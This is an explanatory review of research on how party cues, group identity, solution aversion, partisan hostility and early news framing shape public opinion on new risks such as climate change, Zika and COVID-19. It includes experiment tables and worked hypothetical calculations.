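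Zaller returned to the model twenty years after his book, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). In a 2008 internet survey of registered voters, he found that Democrats and Republicans who knew more about politics were further apart on a wide range of issues, including government action on global warming. Well-informed people's opinions on different issues also tended to go together. In the best-informed quarter of the sample, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured government action on warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. A view about the war has no obvious logical bearing on a view about carbon dioxide. The likelier explanation is that people picked up both views from the same politicians.

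Voters may agree with their party without having taken their views from it, as Zaller acknowledged. Well-informed people may work out their positions from their own values, and people with similar values may end up in the same party. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish shared values from party influence, but an experimenter can test for party influence by changing only the party label on a policy.

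### Experiments that change the party label

In the best-known of these experiments, *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen showed 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative American students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Half read about a generous plan that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The other half read about a harsh plan that paid $250 and little else. No real programme was as generous as the first or as stringent as the second. Cohen also varied whether the report described the plan as backed by 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

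| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Their own party's backing raised support for a plan by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 points among conservatives. Liberals supported a plan harsher than any in the country when Democrats backed it, and conservatives favoured the generous plan most when Republicans backed it. The plan's content made no significant difference to either group's support overall.

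It made a difference when a party backed a plan that went against its usual position. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 on average and the harsh one 3.70. Democratic backing seemed to help the harsh plan more than the generous one, though the evidence for this was weaker. Students evidently noticed what was in the plans, and perhaps found a party more convincing when it departed from its usual position.

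A second experiment divided 54 liberal students into four groups, two of which saw a welfare plan with no party label. Those two groups rated the plans as their ideology would suggest, giving the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh plan 3.31. The order reversed when the plans had party labels, with the harsh plan scoring 5.00 when Democrats supported it and the generous plan scoring 3.20 when Republicans did. The labels influenced students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare just as much as the others.

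Cohen found no sign that party labels made conservative students stop reading, which would be an obvious explanation for why people adopt their party's view. Students who saw labels said they had read just as carefully as those who did not, listed about as many thoughts and remembered about as many details (9.8 on average, against 10.1 without labels).

Learning their party's position seems to change people's idea of the policy itself. In the last experiment, 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme, and some also read that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 4.97 without that information and 3.67 with it. The share who wrote an editorial in favour of the programme, believing that the editorial would inform public policy, was 76% without the information and 29% with it. Students who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to assume that the programme offered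 menial or badly paid work. Almost half of the effect on support was explained by how favourable their thoughts about the programme were. Across the experiments, students claimed that their party's position had mattered much less than the details of the policy.

Cohen expected party cues to have the most influence when a policy is ambiguous and people see their party as relevant to it. Most people know so little about a new risk that proposals for dealing with it are bound to seem ambiguous to them. But a party's view of asteroid defence, for example, might carry little weight until politicians start arguing about asteroids.

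These experiments were small, and Cohen picked students for their strong views. The first experiment had about nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could easily have missed a half-point effect of the plan's content. The party labels also came with quotations in which politicians argued for or against the plan, so the students were responding to more than the labels alone. In a follow-up with 29 liberals that dropped the quotations, Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous plan, but only from 5.20 to 4.07.

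*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) tested whether party endorsements influence people more when the parties are polarised. It asked people about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Its 26 experimental conditions varied the parties' endorsements, how polarised the parties appeared and how strong the arguments on each side were. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which repeated this and three similar studies on language models, the human participants moved toward their party's position only when they read that the parties were polarised. In that case, they also rated the arguments for that position as stronger. In the other conditions, they paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

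This finding means that an endorsement alone need not divide the public over a catastrophic risk. The evidence has limited precision, however, because the smallest group had only 44 people. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on that group's average would be about 0.4 points.

Most such experiments have a further weakness, because the cue is fictional or concerns a position the party has held for years. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) avoided this problem by using Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so that either could truthfully be attributed to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, the study surveyed 1,300 Americans on subjects that included abortion, guns, health care, the minimum wage and climate change, and randomly assigned them to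 a liberal cue, a conservative cue or a control group. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were especially likely to follow him in either direction. A conservative who accepts a liberal policy because Trump supports it is not applying conservative principles, at least on that issue.

People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump. This can be reconciled with Zaller's model, in which inattentive voters resemble each other across party lines because they miss most messages and can't tell who is behind the ones they hear. The survey removed both obstacles by giving every respondent the cue and identifying it as Trump's. The less informed respondents probably also had fewer ideas of their own about the minimum wage to set against his.

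*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, a follow-up with a similar design, found that when an issue mattered to them personally, Republicans were less willing to follow a liberal cue from Trump and more willing to follow a conservative one. A voter with no strong feelings about pandemics or AI has little reason to resist either kind of cue.

### When real parties change position

A survey experiment takes only a few minutes, so the effects it measures may not last. Better evidence comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people before and after politicians take a stand. The order of events helps to show whether a voter who agrees with a candidate on an issue chose the candidate because of that issue or adopted the candidate's view afterwards.

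Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel surveys and found that voters mostly adopted the views of politicians they already supported. Zaller considered it perhaps the strongest evidence to date that presidents and presidential candidates can change their supporters' minds on major issues. But Lenz also found that people gave these borrowed opinions little weight when they decided how to vote.

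Zaller acknowledged that this was a serious problem for a theory of public opinion. Perhaps many people join a party for one or two things they care about and put up with the rest of its programme. If so, a wide party gap on some risk may mean only that supporters know the expected answer. Republican voters who tell a pollster that they oppose climate regulation might not punish a Republican politician who voted for it.

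Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard, in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), happened to be running a panel survey in Denmark when parties suddenly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues. The parties' supporters quickly and substantially changed their opinions too, even when the new position contradicted their previous views. They could not simply have chosen their party for its new position, because they already supported it before the reversal.

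In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two structural welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found much the same. Voters' preferences shifted in response to cuts that their own parties had introduced, which might help explain why parties that cut popular benefits often lose few votes. If voters follow their party even on welfare cuts, whose effects they can check against their own incomes, they seem likely to follow it on a danger they have never seen.

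Both countries had multiparty systems, so following a party's lead is not unique to Americans. But the policies were familiar ones on which the parties had long-standing reputations, and none of this evidence concerns a new catastrophic risk.

Voters also influence parties, because politicians choose positions they expect the public to accept. Zaller came to think that his book had exaggerated the power of cues by ignoring this. His example was John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment. Some apparent cues therefore partly reflect politicians' predictions of what voters already want. This objection applies less to the Danish reversals than to most evidence, because supporters changed their opinions after the parties had changed their positions.

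### Evidence that arguments still matter

John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), challenged the conclusion that voters follow their party whatever the policy contains. People rarely know much about a policy, so they may rely on party cues in surveys only because they have no other information. In two experiments, Bullock gave participants substantial information about a policy as well as the parties' positions. The information affected their opinions at least as much as the cues did. He also found no sign that cues stopped people from thinking about the policy, as Cohen did when he measured effort.

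NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about policies made people less likely to let party cues determine their opinions. Encouraging participants to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. Pate and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a 2007 American energy law, in which asking people to justify their opinions did not change those opinions. Telling people that they would have to justify their party affiliation made them agree with their party more. These results suggest that thinking harder does little to reduce party influence when people lack information about a policy.

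Facts can also affect views of unfamiliar technologies. In a study published in 2015, which Pate and colleagues also repeated, Toby Bolsen and Druckman asked people about fracking and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that few Americans could have had firm views on. Scientific information about the technologies raised support for them, while information that politicised the science could lower it.

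The most direct test of whether party leaders' cues stop arguments from persuading people is *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand. They showed American partisans arguments and evidence on many current policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions influenced opinion, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded participants about as much whether or not they had been told that their leader disagreed.

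### How cues can dominate without blocking arguments

A party cue can have a larger effect than an argument without reducing the argument's effect. Suppose 50% of a party's supporters favour a safety rule, a good argument for it adds 6 points, and news that their leader opposes it subtracts 10. If the two effects are independent, support is 40% with the cue alone and 46% with both. A researcher who compares the sizes of the two effects will conclude that party matters more than policy, while one who compares 40% with 46% will conclude that partisans still respond to arguments. Both would be right, though support would have fallen overall from 50% to 46%.

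How much party positions matter relative to policy content depends on the setting. Berinsky compared the two in a 2009 study of 4,019 American adults. Switching both parties from opposing a military intervention in South Korea to supporting it increased public support by 12% to 22%, while changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%. Bullock's participants had much more information about the policy, which probably explains why content mattered more in his experiments. Cohen's participants also had a good deal of information, but they were committed partisans reading about welfare, which the parties had fought over for decades.

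Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found that signs of polarisation reduced the effect of good arguments, whereas Tappin and his colleagues found that contrary cues left it essentially intact. The first study gave people arguments for and against a policy and described the parties as far apart, so participants could choose the argument that suited their side. The second tested whether one persuasive message could overcome one leader's disagreement. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but confirming this would take an experiment that varies both the arguments and the party cues. Tappin and his colleagues offer better evidence on the narrower question of whether partisans can absorb an argument that their leader rejects, because they tested it directly and on many issues.

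Outside an experiment, people must first hear an argument before it can affect them. This is Zaller's first step, and it explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. In the invented safety rule example, the argument raises support by 6 points among people who hear it, and a contrary cue lowers support by 10 among people who receive it. If a fifth of the party's supporters hear the argument and four-fifths learn where their leader stands, the argument adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points to support across the party and the cue takes away 0.8 × 10 = 8. The cue's effect is less than twice as large as the argument's among people who receive both, but nearly seven times as large across the whole party.

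It is reasonable to assume that, for most risks, party cues reach more voters than arguments about the risk itself. A leader's position fits into a headline, while the case for monitoring dangerous pathogens takes several minutes to explain and interests few people who aren't already worried. An emergency can change that, because people then want information. It also gives politicians a reason to comment every day, which is partly why researchers were so interested in testing cues during COVID-19.

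## Why does a party difference turn into loyalty and hostility?

Voters can learn from party cues which view goes with their party, but most of these differences stay mild. Few people would end a friendship over the risks of carbon nanotubes, for example. On a few risks, though, people see members of their own party who take the other side's view as disloyal, and they feel contempt for the other party's supporters for holding it.

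Few risks divide the public this way. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, point out that Americans hardly argue about medical X-rays, the magnetic fields of power lines or genetically modified food, though the last bitterly divides people in France. They also compare the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. In 2007 and 2008, more than 90% of the relevant age group was getting the hepatitis B vaccine, while dozens of states rejected bills to make the HPV vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls.

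Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues argue that how parents first heard of each vaccine mattered. Health agencies had routinely added the hepatitis B vaccine to the lists of vaccines required for school, so most parents learned of it from their child's doctor. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer, wanting to dominate the market before a competitor arrived, sought fast-track approval for a vaccine for girls and women only and campaigned for state laws to require it. Parents therefore learned of it from political news, where some commentators called it the "slut shot" and others accused conservatives of caring more about virginity than about life. The researchers call such lines *culturally antagonistic memes*, meaning inflammatory arguments that members of one group use to stigmatise another. Once people attach these memes to a risk, a person's position on the risk signals which group they belong to.

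The two vaccines were not a perfect match. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so a parent could agree to that vaccine without thinking about a daughter's sex life. But the comparison suggests that a risk's physical features alone don't determine whether it divides people.

### When it pays to agree with one's friends

*Identity-protective cognition* means judging evidence so as to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, explain why a sensible person might do this. Their argument has four steps:

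1. One person's belief about a danger to society has almost no effect on the danger.
2. If a view has become a mark of membership, someone who rejects it can lose the support of people they depend on.
3. Most people therefore gain more by agreeing with their group than by being right.
4. People respond to this incentive, usually without noticing, by accepting evidence that suits their group and explaining away the rest.

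Their examples are an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus on it is a hoax. Coworkers could start to avoid either of them.

A person gains by conforming to their friends' view if *c* > *dL*, where *c* is what they would lose by disagreeing with their friends, *d* is the amount by which their own accurate belief lowers the probability of a disaster, and *L* is what they would lose in that disaster. Suppose that a disaster would become 10 percentage points less likely if 100 million more people took it seriously. Each of them would contribute 0.1 ÷ 100,000,000, or one in a billion. For someone who values their own loss at $10 million, being right is worth one cent, so even slight social discomfort outweighs it. But if all 100 million reason this way, they forgo the whole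 10-point reduction. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues call the resulting habits "individually rational, if collectively disastrous".

The argument assumes that people count only their own losses, but the same one-in-a-billion reduction in risk also protects everyone else. If 300 million people have $10 million each at stake, the reduction is worth $3 million in total. Someone who cared about a stranger a thousandth as much as about themselves would value it at $3,000, which would justify a lot of social awkwardness. People probably don't think of their opinions as having this effect, so the argument may describe their behaviour well enough, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is rational for anyone who cares about others.

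The argument also fits some risks better than others. Hardly anyone can protect themselves from climate change by holding the right opinion about it, but people can often protect themselves from an infection that way. On the same valuation, a vaccine that cuts someone's chance of dying by one in a thousand is worth $10,000 to them, a million times as much as the one cent. Identity-protective cognition should therefore be weaker where a mistake endangers the person who makes it.

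Another difficulty is that friends only observe what someone says, so the refinery worker could worry in private and keep quiet at lunch. Kahan, Peters and colleagues reply that people also want to avoid the discomfort of a belief that clashes with their values, so their private beliefs tend to follow the group too. Some people may still say what the group expects without believing it. That would fit Lenz's finding that voters give borrowed opinions little weight at elections.

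The second step helps explain why so many party differences stay mild. Someone who hears one party's position on an unfamiliar risk has little reason to defend it until the people around them start to care. Few people have friends with a view on supervolcanoes, for example, so disagreements about them rarely end friendships.

### Does scientific knowledge bring the sides together?

If people disagreed about climate change because the science is hard, those who understand science better should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this by asking a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also gave the participants a test of basic science (do antibiotics kill viruses?) and 14 mathematical word problems to measure their *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers.

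The study grouped people by cultural values instead of party. *Hierarchical individualists* accept a ranked society and dislike collective interference in individual decisions, while *egalitarian communitarians* want more equality and more collective responsibility. The first group rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. The typical member of each group was an independent, leaning Republican in the first and Democratic in the second. Yet the two groups' views on climate change differed more than party and ideology alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

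The gaps between the two groups over climate change and nuclear power were wider among people with higher combined scores in science and mathematics. As scores rose, worry about climate change rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

These correlations are small. If the standard deviation of opinion within each group were 3.4, as it was in the whole sample, a one-standard-deviation rise in knowledge would widen the gap by about (0.08 + 0.12) × 3.4, or 0.7 points. The average gap was already 4.25 points. The data are good evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap, but much weaker evidence that it widens it.

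The data also do not show why more knowledgeable people are further apart. Kahan, Peters and colleagues suggested that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position, but they called this provisional and asked for experiments to test it. Zaller's model offers a simpler explanation, if people who do well on science tests also follow the news more closely.

A later experiment by Kahan and other colleagues seemed to support the idea that people use their reasoning skills selectively. Participants read a table of results on whether gun control reduces crime. In an invented example, crime fell in 220 cities with a handgun ban and rose in 80, and fell in 90 cities without a ban and rose in 10. At a glance the ban looks effective, because 220 is the biggest number. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without one. Someone who favours gun control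 might stop at the first impression, while an opponent who is good with numbers has a reason to keep calculating. *Motivated numeracy* is the claim that numerate people use their skill selectively in this way, so those who are best with numbers end up the most biased.

Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test with a large sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance. They did not reproduce the finding that more numerate people were more prone to motivated reasoning. The survey pattern still holds, since better-informed partisans are further apart on climate change in Gallup's data too. But the failed replication removes the best-known experimental support for the idea that they are further apart because they reason skilfully in their group's defence.

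### Loyalty, or different ideas of whom to believe?

*Directional motivated reasoning* is reasoning toward a conclusion one wants. Identity-protective cognition is a form of it in which people want whatever conclusion keeps them in agreement with their group. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that the evidence is equally consistent with the theory that Democrats and Republicans both want accurate beliefs but disagree about which sources are credible.

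Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that some danger is real, and both hear a scientific panel warn of it. One believes such panels are four times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not, so her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The other believes the scientists would issue the warning either way, to keep their grants, so his odds stay at 1:1, or 50%. They now differ by 30 percentage points after hearing the same warning, though neither was trying to please anyone.

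The usual signs of motivated reasoning are that people look for information that agrees with them, judge it to be stronger and argue against the rest. Honest reasoners do much the same, so these signs don't prove that someone's reasoning is motivated. A doctor who is sure that smoking causes cancer has good reason to check a study that denies it more carefully than one that confirms it.

However, loyalty may influence whom people trust. A Republican might distrust climate scientists because politicians he admires have attacked them, or because trusting them would embarrass him among his friends. He could then reason correctly from a source he chose for the wrong reasons. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to keep the sources the same and vary something else, such as whether people are rewarded for accuracy or whether their friends will see their answers.

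If distrust is the obstacle, a more trusted messenger could persuade people with the same facts. If people fear for their standing, the messenger would also have to make it safe for them to agree.

### Tying a new virus to old quarrels

To study how a risk becomes divisive, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues chose the Zika virus, which mosquitoes carry and which can cause severe birth defects. In the spring of 2016 Americans had heard of Zika, but their opinions about it did not vary meaningfully with ideology or religion. A survey on climate change couldn't show this change, because people had already been arguing about climate change for years.

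The researchers gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories about Zika, all with the same health information and advice. One was a plain public health story. Another opened with a warning from a group called Save our Planet that global warming could spread Zika, and listed other harms from warming. The third opened with a similar warning from a group called Protect America's Borders, which blamed a "flood of illegal immigrants". Participants then rated the risk of Zika to Americans' health and how much they worried that it would reach their area. The table shows each group's average concern, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

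| Cultural outlook | Public health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Egalitarian communitarians were 0.45 standard deviations more worried than hierarchical individualists after the public health story and 0.74 more worried after the global warming story. After the immigration story, hierarchical individualists were more worried by 0.21 standard deviations. So the same people might fear a virus more or less than the other group does, depending on which political dispute they associate it with. A fixed difference in how fearful each group is of disease would not easily explain this.

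Most of the evidence comes from the immigration story. It shifted the gap by 0.66, more than twice the margin of error on such a change. The warming story widened the gap by 0.29, about the size of that margin, and did not make even egalitarian communitarians more worried. Average concern across the sample was slightly lower with the warming story than with the plain one, so an environmental group that tried to use Zika to win people over might have made the public less worried.

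Cultural outlook and the choice of story together explained only about 5% of the variation in concern. The two most opposed groups also differed after the plain story, perhaps because communitarians were more willing to rely on public health measures.

Both politically charged stories seemed to leave people slightly worse informed about Zika. Scores on a set of questions about the virus were 0.12 standard deviations lower than after the public health story. Some people also became more willing to believe false claims that made Zika sound frightening, such as that there was an outbreak in Europe, when fear of Zika suited their side. These were egalitarian communitarians who read about global warming and hierarchical individualists who read about immigration. Among people one standard deviation above average in science comprehension, the chance of making that mistake was 27 percentage points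 higher when fear suited their side than when it didn't. Among people of average comprehension, the rise was about 4 points and could have been due to chance.

One of the false claims was that people always show symptoms soon after being infected. The claim sounds alarming, but a man who believed it might think he could not infect his partner as long as he felt well. An error that suited his political side could therefore have harmed people in his own home.

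Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues consider the larger effect on people with better science comprehension their most compelling evidence, but it is fragile. When they allowed the effect of the stories to depend on science comprehension, the share of variation in false beliefs that their model explained rose only from 31% to 32%. That improvement was just within the conventional 0.05 limit for statistical significance (*F*(4, 2254) = 2.46, *p* ≈ 0.04). Given the failed replication of motivated numeracy, a result this close to the limit should also be tested in a replication.

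The stories did not change support for policies against Zika. Most participants already favoured such measures, so there was little room for an increase. The researchers expect that repeated exposure would have had more effect, which is possible, but they tested only a single exposure.

The researchers could not reproduce the experiment's results when they replaced cultural outlook with a left–right measure of politics. They take this as evidence that participants were not just following partisan sources. But they also regard the two measures as alternative ways of capturing the same group loyalties, in which case the left–right measure should produce at least a weaker effect. Until someone shows the effect using party affiliation, the experiment supports a claim about cultural groups that only partly overlap with Democrats and Republicans.

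The stories also combined the hostile rhetoric with a campaign group that some readers would distrust and a cause that some would oppose. A reader who thinks that Protect America's Borders exaggerates everything has a reason to discount its warning about Zika, which is the same explanation that Druckman and McGrath propose for climate change. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues object that people who follow a source to save effort should do so less if they are good at reasoning. That objection is weak against Zaller's model, in which people need some political knowledge to recognise which messages come from the other side.

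### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also play down a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In the three studies on the environment, they traced Republicans' scepticism partly to a conflict between their values and the most discussed solutions. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

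The remaining study tested whether the left does the same, using gun control and violence by intruders in people's homes. Liberals were much more concerned about intruders when told that gun control would reduce the violence than when told that it would worsen it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). How often burglars attack people doesn't depend on which remedy works, so in principle their concern should have been the same in both cases.

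Unlike identity-protective cognition, solution aversion doesn't require a group. A hermit who hates taxes could doubt climate change because he fears a carbon tax. The two explanations therefore predict different responses to a new remedy. If people object to the original remedy, offering a different one should make them more willing to accept the problem, even if their friends' views stay the same. If they fear for their standing among friends, a new remedy should make little difference until their friends accept it too.

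But a person seeking accuracy might behave the same way. A liberal told that gun control causes more break-ins may suspect that the gun lobby wrote the text, and so discount the rest of it. A conservative who always hears about climate change together with higher taxes may suspect that the advocates wanted the taxes first. Both would be judging how far to trust the source, which is Druckman and McGrath's alternative. Campbell and Kay acknowledged that other factors influence how people see a remedy, and that studies with larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

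An attractive remedy is also probably not enough to make people worry. Most conservative Republicans in the Yale and George Mason poll supported paying farmers to store carbon in their soil, but few wanted global warming to be a high priority. Disliking a remedy can plausibly add to people's doubts about a risk, but the doubts may remain after the remedy is dropped, especially if they have become part of a group's identity over the years.

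Solution aversion implies that which side doubts a new risk may depend on the first remedy people hear about. Liberals might be the sceptics if the first proposal against engineered viruses were to close the borders, while conservatives might be if it were to license every private laboratory. The Zika experiment fits solution aversion too, because the group that warned about immigration also wanted to restrict it. The experiment therefore can't separate solution aversion from group loyalty either.

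### Can hostility come before the disagreement?

The theories so far are about what people want for themselves or their own side. Hostility toward the other party's supporters, known as affective polarisation, could divide people over a risk more directly. Someone who thinks the other party is dishonest will doubt its warnings about any danger, and may enjoy rejecting its advice. Republicans' reaction against Democratic climate messengers could be an example.

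It is hard to show that hostility comes before disagreement about a danger, because a long argument about the danger can also make people dislike each other. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to check the order. The political scientists James Druckman, Samara Klar, Yanna Krupnikov, Matthew Levendusky and John Barry Ryan had measured hostility in an online panel of Americans before the pandemic, and they surveyed the same people again after it began for *Affective Polarization, Local Contexts, and Public Opinion in America* (2021). People's earlier hostility was strongly associated with their attitudes to the pandemic, although the association was weaker in places with severe outbreaks.

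Disagreement about COVID-19 could not have caused hostility that existed before the virus appeared. The weaker association in badly hit places also fits the formula *c* > *dL*, because a mistake has worse consequences where many people are seriously ill. But places with severe early outbreaks differed from the rest of the country in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The same five researchers describe a possible mechanism in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* (2020). They argue that very hostile partisans treat even ostensibly apolitical issues and institutions as political. In an experiment, they asked some people to judge the United States' response to COVID-19 and others to judge the Trump administration's response. Hostile partisans gave much the same answer whichever question they were asked, while less hostile partisans distinguished between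 the country and the administration.

If people hostile to the other party interpret a question about their country as one about Trump, they may not need a party cue to take sides on a new danger, because they can guess where the other party stands and react to that. This could explain how a division over a risk spreads from one question to the next, until people treat even a neutral question about a virus as one about parties.

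Neither study establishes that hostility caused the attitudes. In its review of the experiment, the Polarization Research Lab praises the use of measurements from before and after the outbreak, but points out that political leaders' rhetoric or echo chambers could have caused both the hostility and the division over the issue. Measuring hostility before the outbreak rules out the pandemic as its cause, but not a third factor that was already present.

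An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that half of a party's supporters watch an angry news channel. Among viewers, 80% hate the other party and 80% dismiss some new disease. Among non-viewers, both figures are 20%. Within each group, hatred and dismissal are independent of each other. Then 68% of the supporters who hate the other party dismiss the disease, compared with 32% of those who don't. Hostility predicts a 36-point difference in dismissal, even though in this example it has no effect on dismissal and the channel accounts for the whole difference.

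The experiment does not solve this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the wording of the question, not the level of hostility. Researchers could get better evidence by reducing hostility in a random half of a sample and later checking whether those people had less partisan views on a new danger. Hostility helps predict who will divide over a risk, and it is probably one of several causes.

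### Which parts survive the criticism

The best-supported claim, and the most modest, is that people's reactions to a new danger depend partly on which existing dispute they connect it with. The connection can even reverse which group is more afraid. The immigration story in the Zika experiment shows this reasonably clearly, but only for cultural groups and only after one reading. The finding that scientific knowledge does not bring the two sides together on climate change is also secure, because it appears in separate surveys.

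The evidence is weakest for the claim that the best reasoners are the most biased. It consists of small correlations, one borderline result and an experiment that did not replicate.

The remaining dispute is about motive, and the evidence so far can't settle it. No study described here varied what people's friends would think of them, so the claim that people conform to protect their standing still rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is plausible for climate change, where a mistaken opinion does the individual almost no harm. It is less convincing for a disease people might catch, and it hardly applies to a risk their friends have never discussed.

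## Do early framing and early party associations last?

The first months of publicity about a new danger might matter most, because few people have an opinion yet. This could happen in two ways, which need different evidence. The first *frame* people hear may keep shaping their opinion. A frame is a presentation of an issue that stresses some considerations over others, such as safety, jobs or national rivalry. It may also be that the first party to take up an issue stays associated with it, and the other party's supporters settle on the opposite side. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, voters could forget an early news story within days and still remember for decades which party campaigned on the subject.

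### How long one news story works

In a typical framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different articles about the same subject and then ask for their opinions. Suppose one article about a virus laboratory stresses the vaccines it might produce and another stresses the chance of a leak. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second support funding the laboratory, the framing effect is 15 percentage points.

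These are *emphasis frames*, which draw attention to different but relevant considerations. *Equivalency frames* put the same fact in different words, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". News stories mostly use emphasis frames. Someone whose opinion changes after reading such a story may have learned something, so a framing effect is not necessarily a sign of gullibility.

To find out whether a framing effect lasts, researchers have to question the same people again later. Only a handful of studies had done so when Lecheler wrote *Framing politics* (2010), and their results conflicted. Some, including James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's 2003 study, concluded that framing effects fade quickly, while others found that they could persist. Most of these studies showed people one strong frame, then measured opinion immediately and once more later, with little justification for the interval.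 If an effect has disappeared by a single follow-up, researchers can't tell when it did.

In *Getting real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese reported an experiment with 625 participants that measured a framing effect after one day, one week and two weeks. The effect was "surprisingly persistent". It lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge and faded much faster among those who knew a lot or a little. This fits Zaller's model, in which moderately attentive people are often the easiest to persuade.

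Two weeks is very short compared with a political dispute. The party gap on whether global warming had begun, for example, took about a decade to open. The participants also saw the frame only once, in an experiment, and Lecheler herself questioned the value of an effect that "only holds in the vacuum of a single exposure". Outside an experiment, people see some frames repeatedly and hear opponents answer them.

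### Repetition, strong opinions and replies

Repetition might make a frame last for two reasons. It keeps certain ideas *accessible* (easy to bring to mind), and it gives people another chance to learn what they missed or forgot. But accessibility fades quickly when the subject drops out of the news, and people gradually forget what they learned. Repeating a frame may also have no effect if people find it irrelevant.

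Lecheler tested the effect of repeating a frame in an experiment with 1,324 participants, measuring opinion immediately and at four later points. Her thesis reports that repetition consolidated the frame's effect, more so when the two exposures were close together. The published version, *What a difference a day makes?*, concludes more cautiously that repetition does not systematically strengthen the effect, although a short delay between exposures can.

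A hypothetical example shows why the time between exposures matters. Suppose a frame raises support for a safety rule by 8 points, half of any remaining effect disappears each week, and each new exposure adds another 8 points. For people who see the frame every week, the effect rises from 8 points to 12, then 14, and never passes 16. For people who see it every four weeks, only half a point is left when the next exposure arrives, so the effect never rises much above 8.5.

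By the same arithmetic, speaking first can be a disadvantage, because a later opposing frame of equal strength has to offset only whatever remains of the first frame's effect. The table shows the combined effect on support just after the opposing frame, for people who retain different shares of the first frame's effect.

| Share of effect kept each week | Opposing frame arrives after one week | Opposing frame arrives after four weeks |
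|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 points | −7.5 points |
| 80% | −1.6 points | −4.7 points |
| 95% | −0.4 points | −1.5 points |

Before running the experiment, Lecheler predicted that the later frame would have more influence in all six cases, and that its advantage would be larger when the earlier frame had had longer to fade. The published results confirm the main part of this prediction, that the latest frame has the strongest influence on opinion. Participants who knew more about politics were less prone to this *recency effect* and showed stronger signs of a cumulative effect from repeated frames, so a single story may have little effect on them even if a series of similar stories does.

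Competing frames work differently when people see them together. Lecheler describes an experiment by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault in which participants who saw two opposing frames at once were less influenced by them and relied more on their own beliefs. When Dennis Chong and Druckman instead spread competing messages over time, with a second test after three weeks, they found that people did not necessarily weigh one against the other. A televised debate about a risk may therefore leave people closer to their existing values than a month of alarming stories followed by a month of reassuring ones, even if the arguments are the same.

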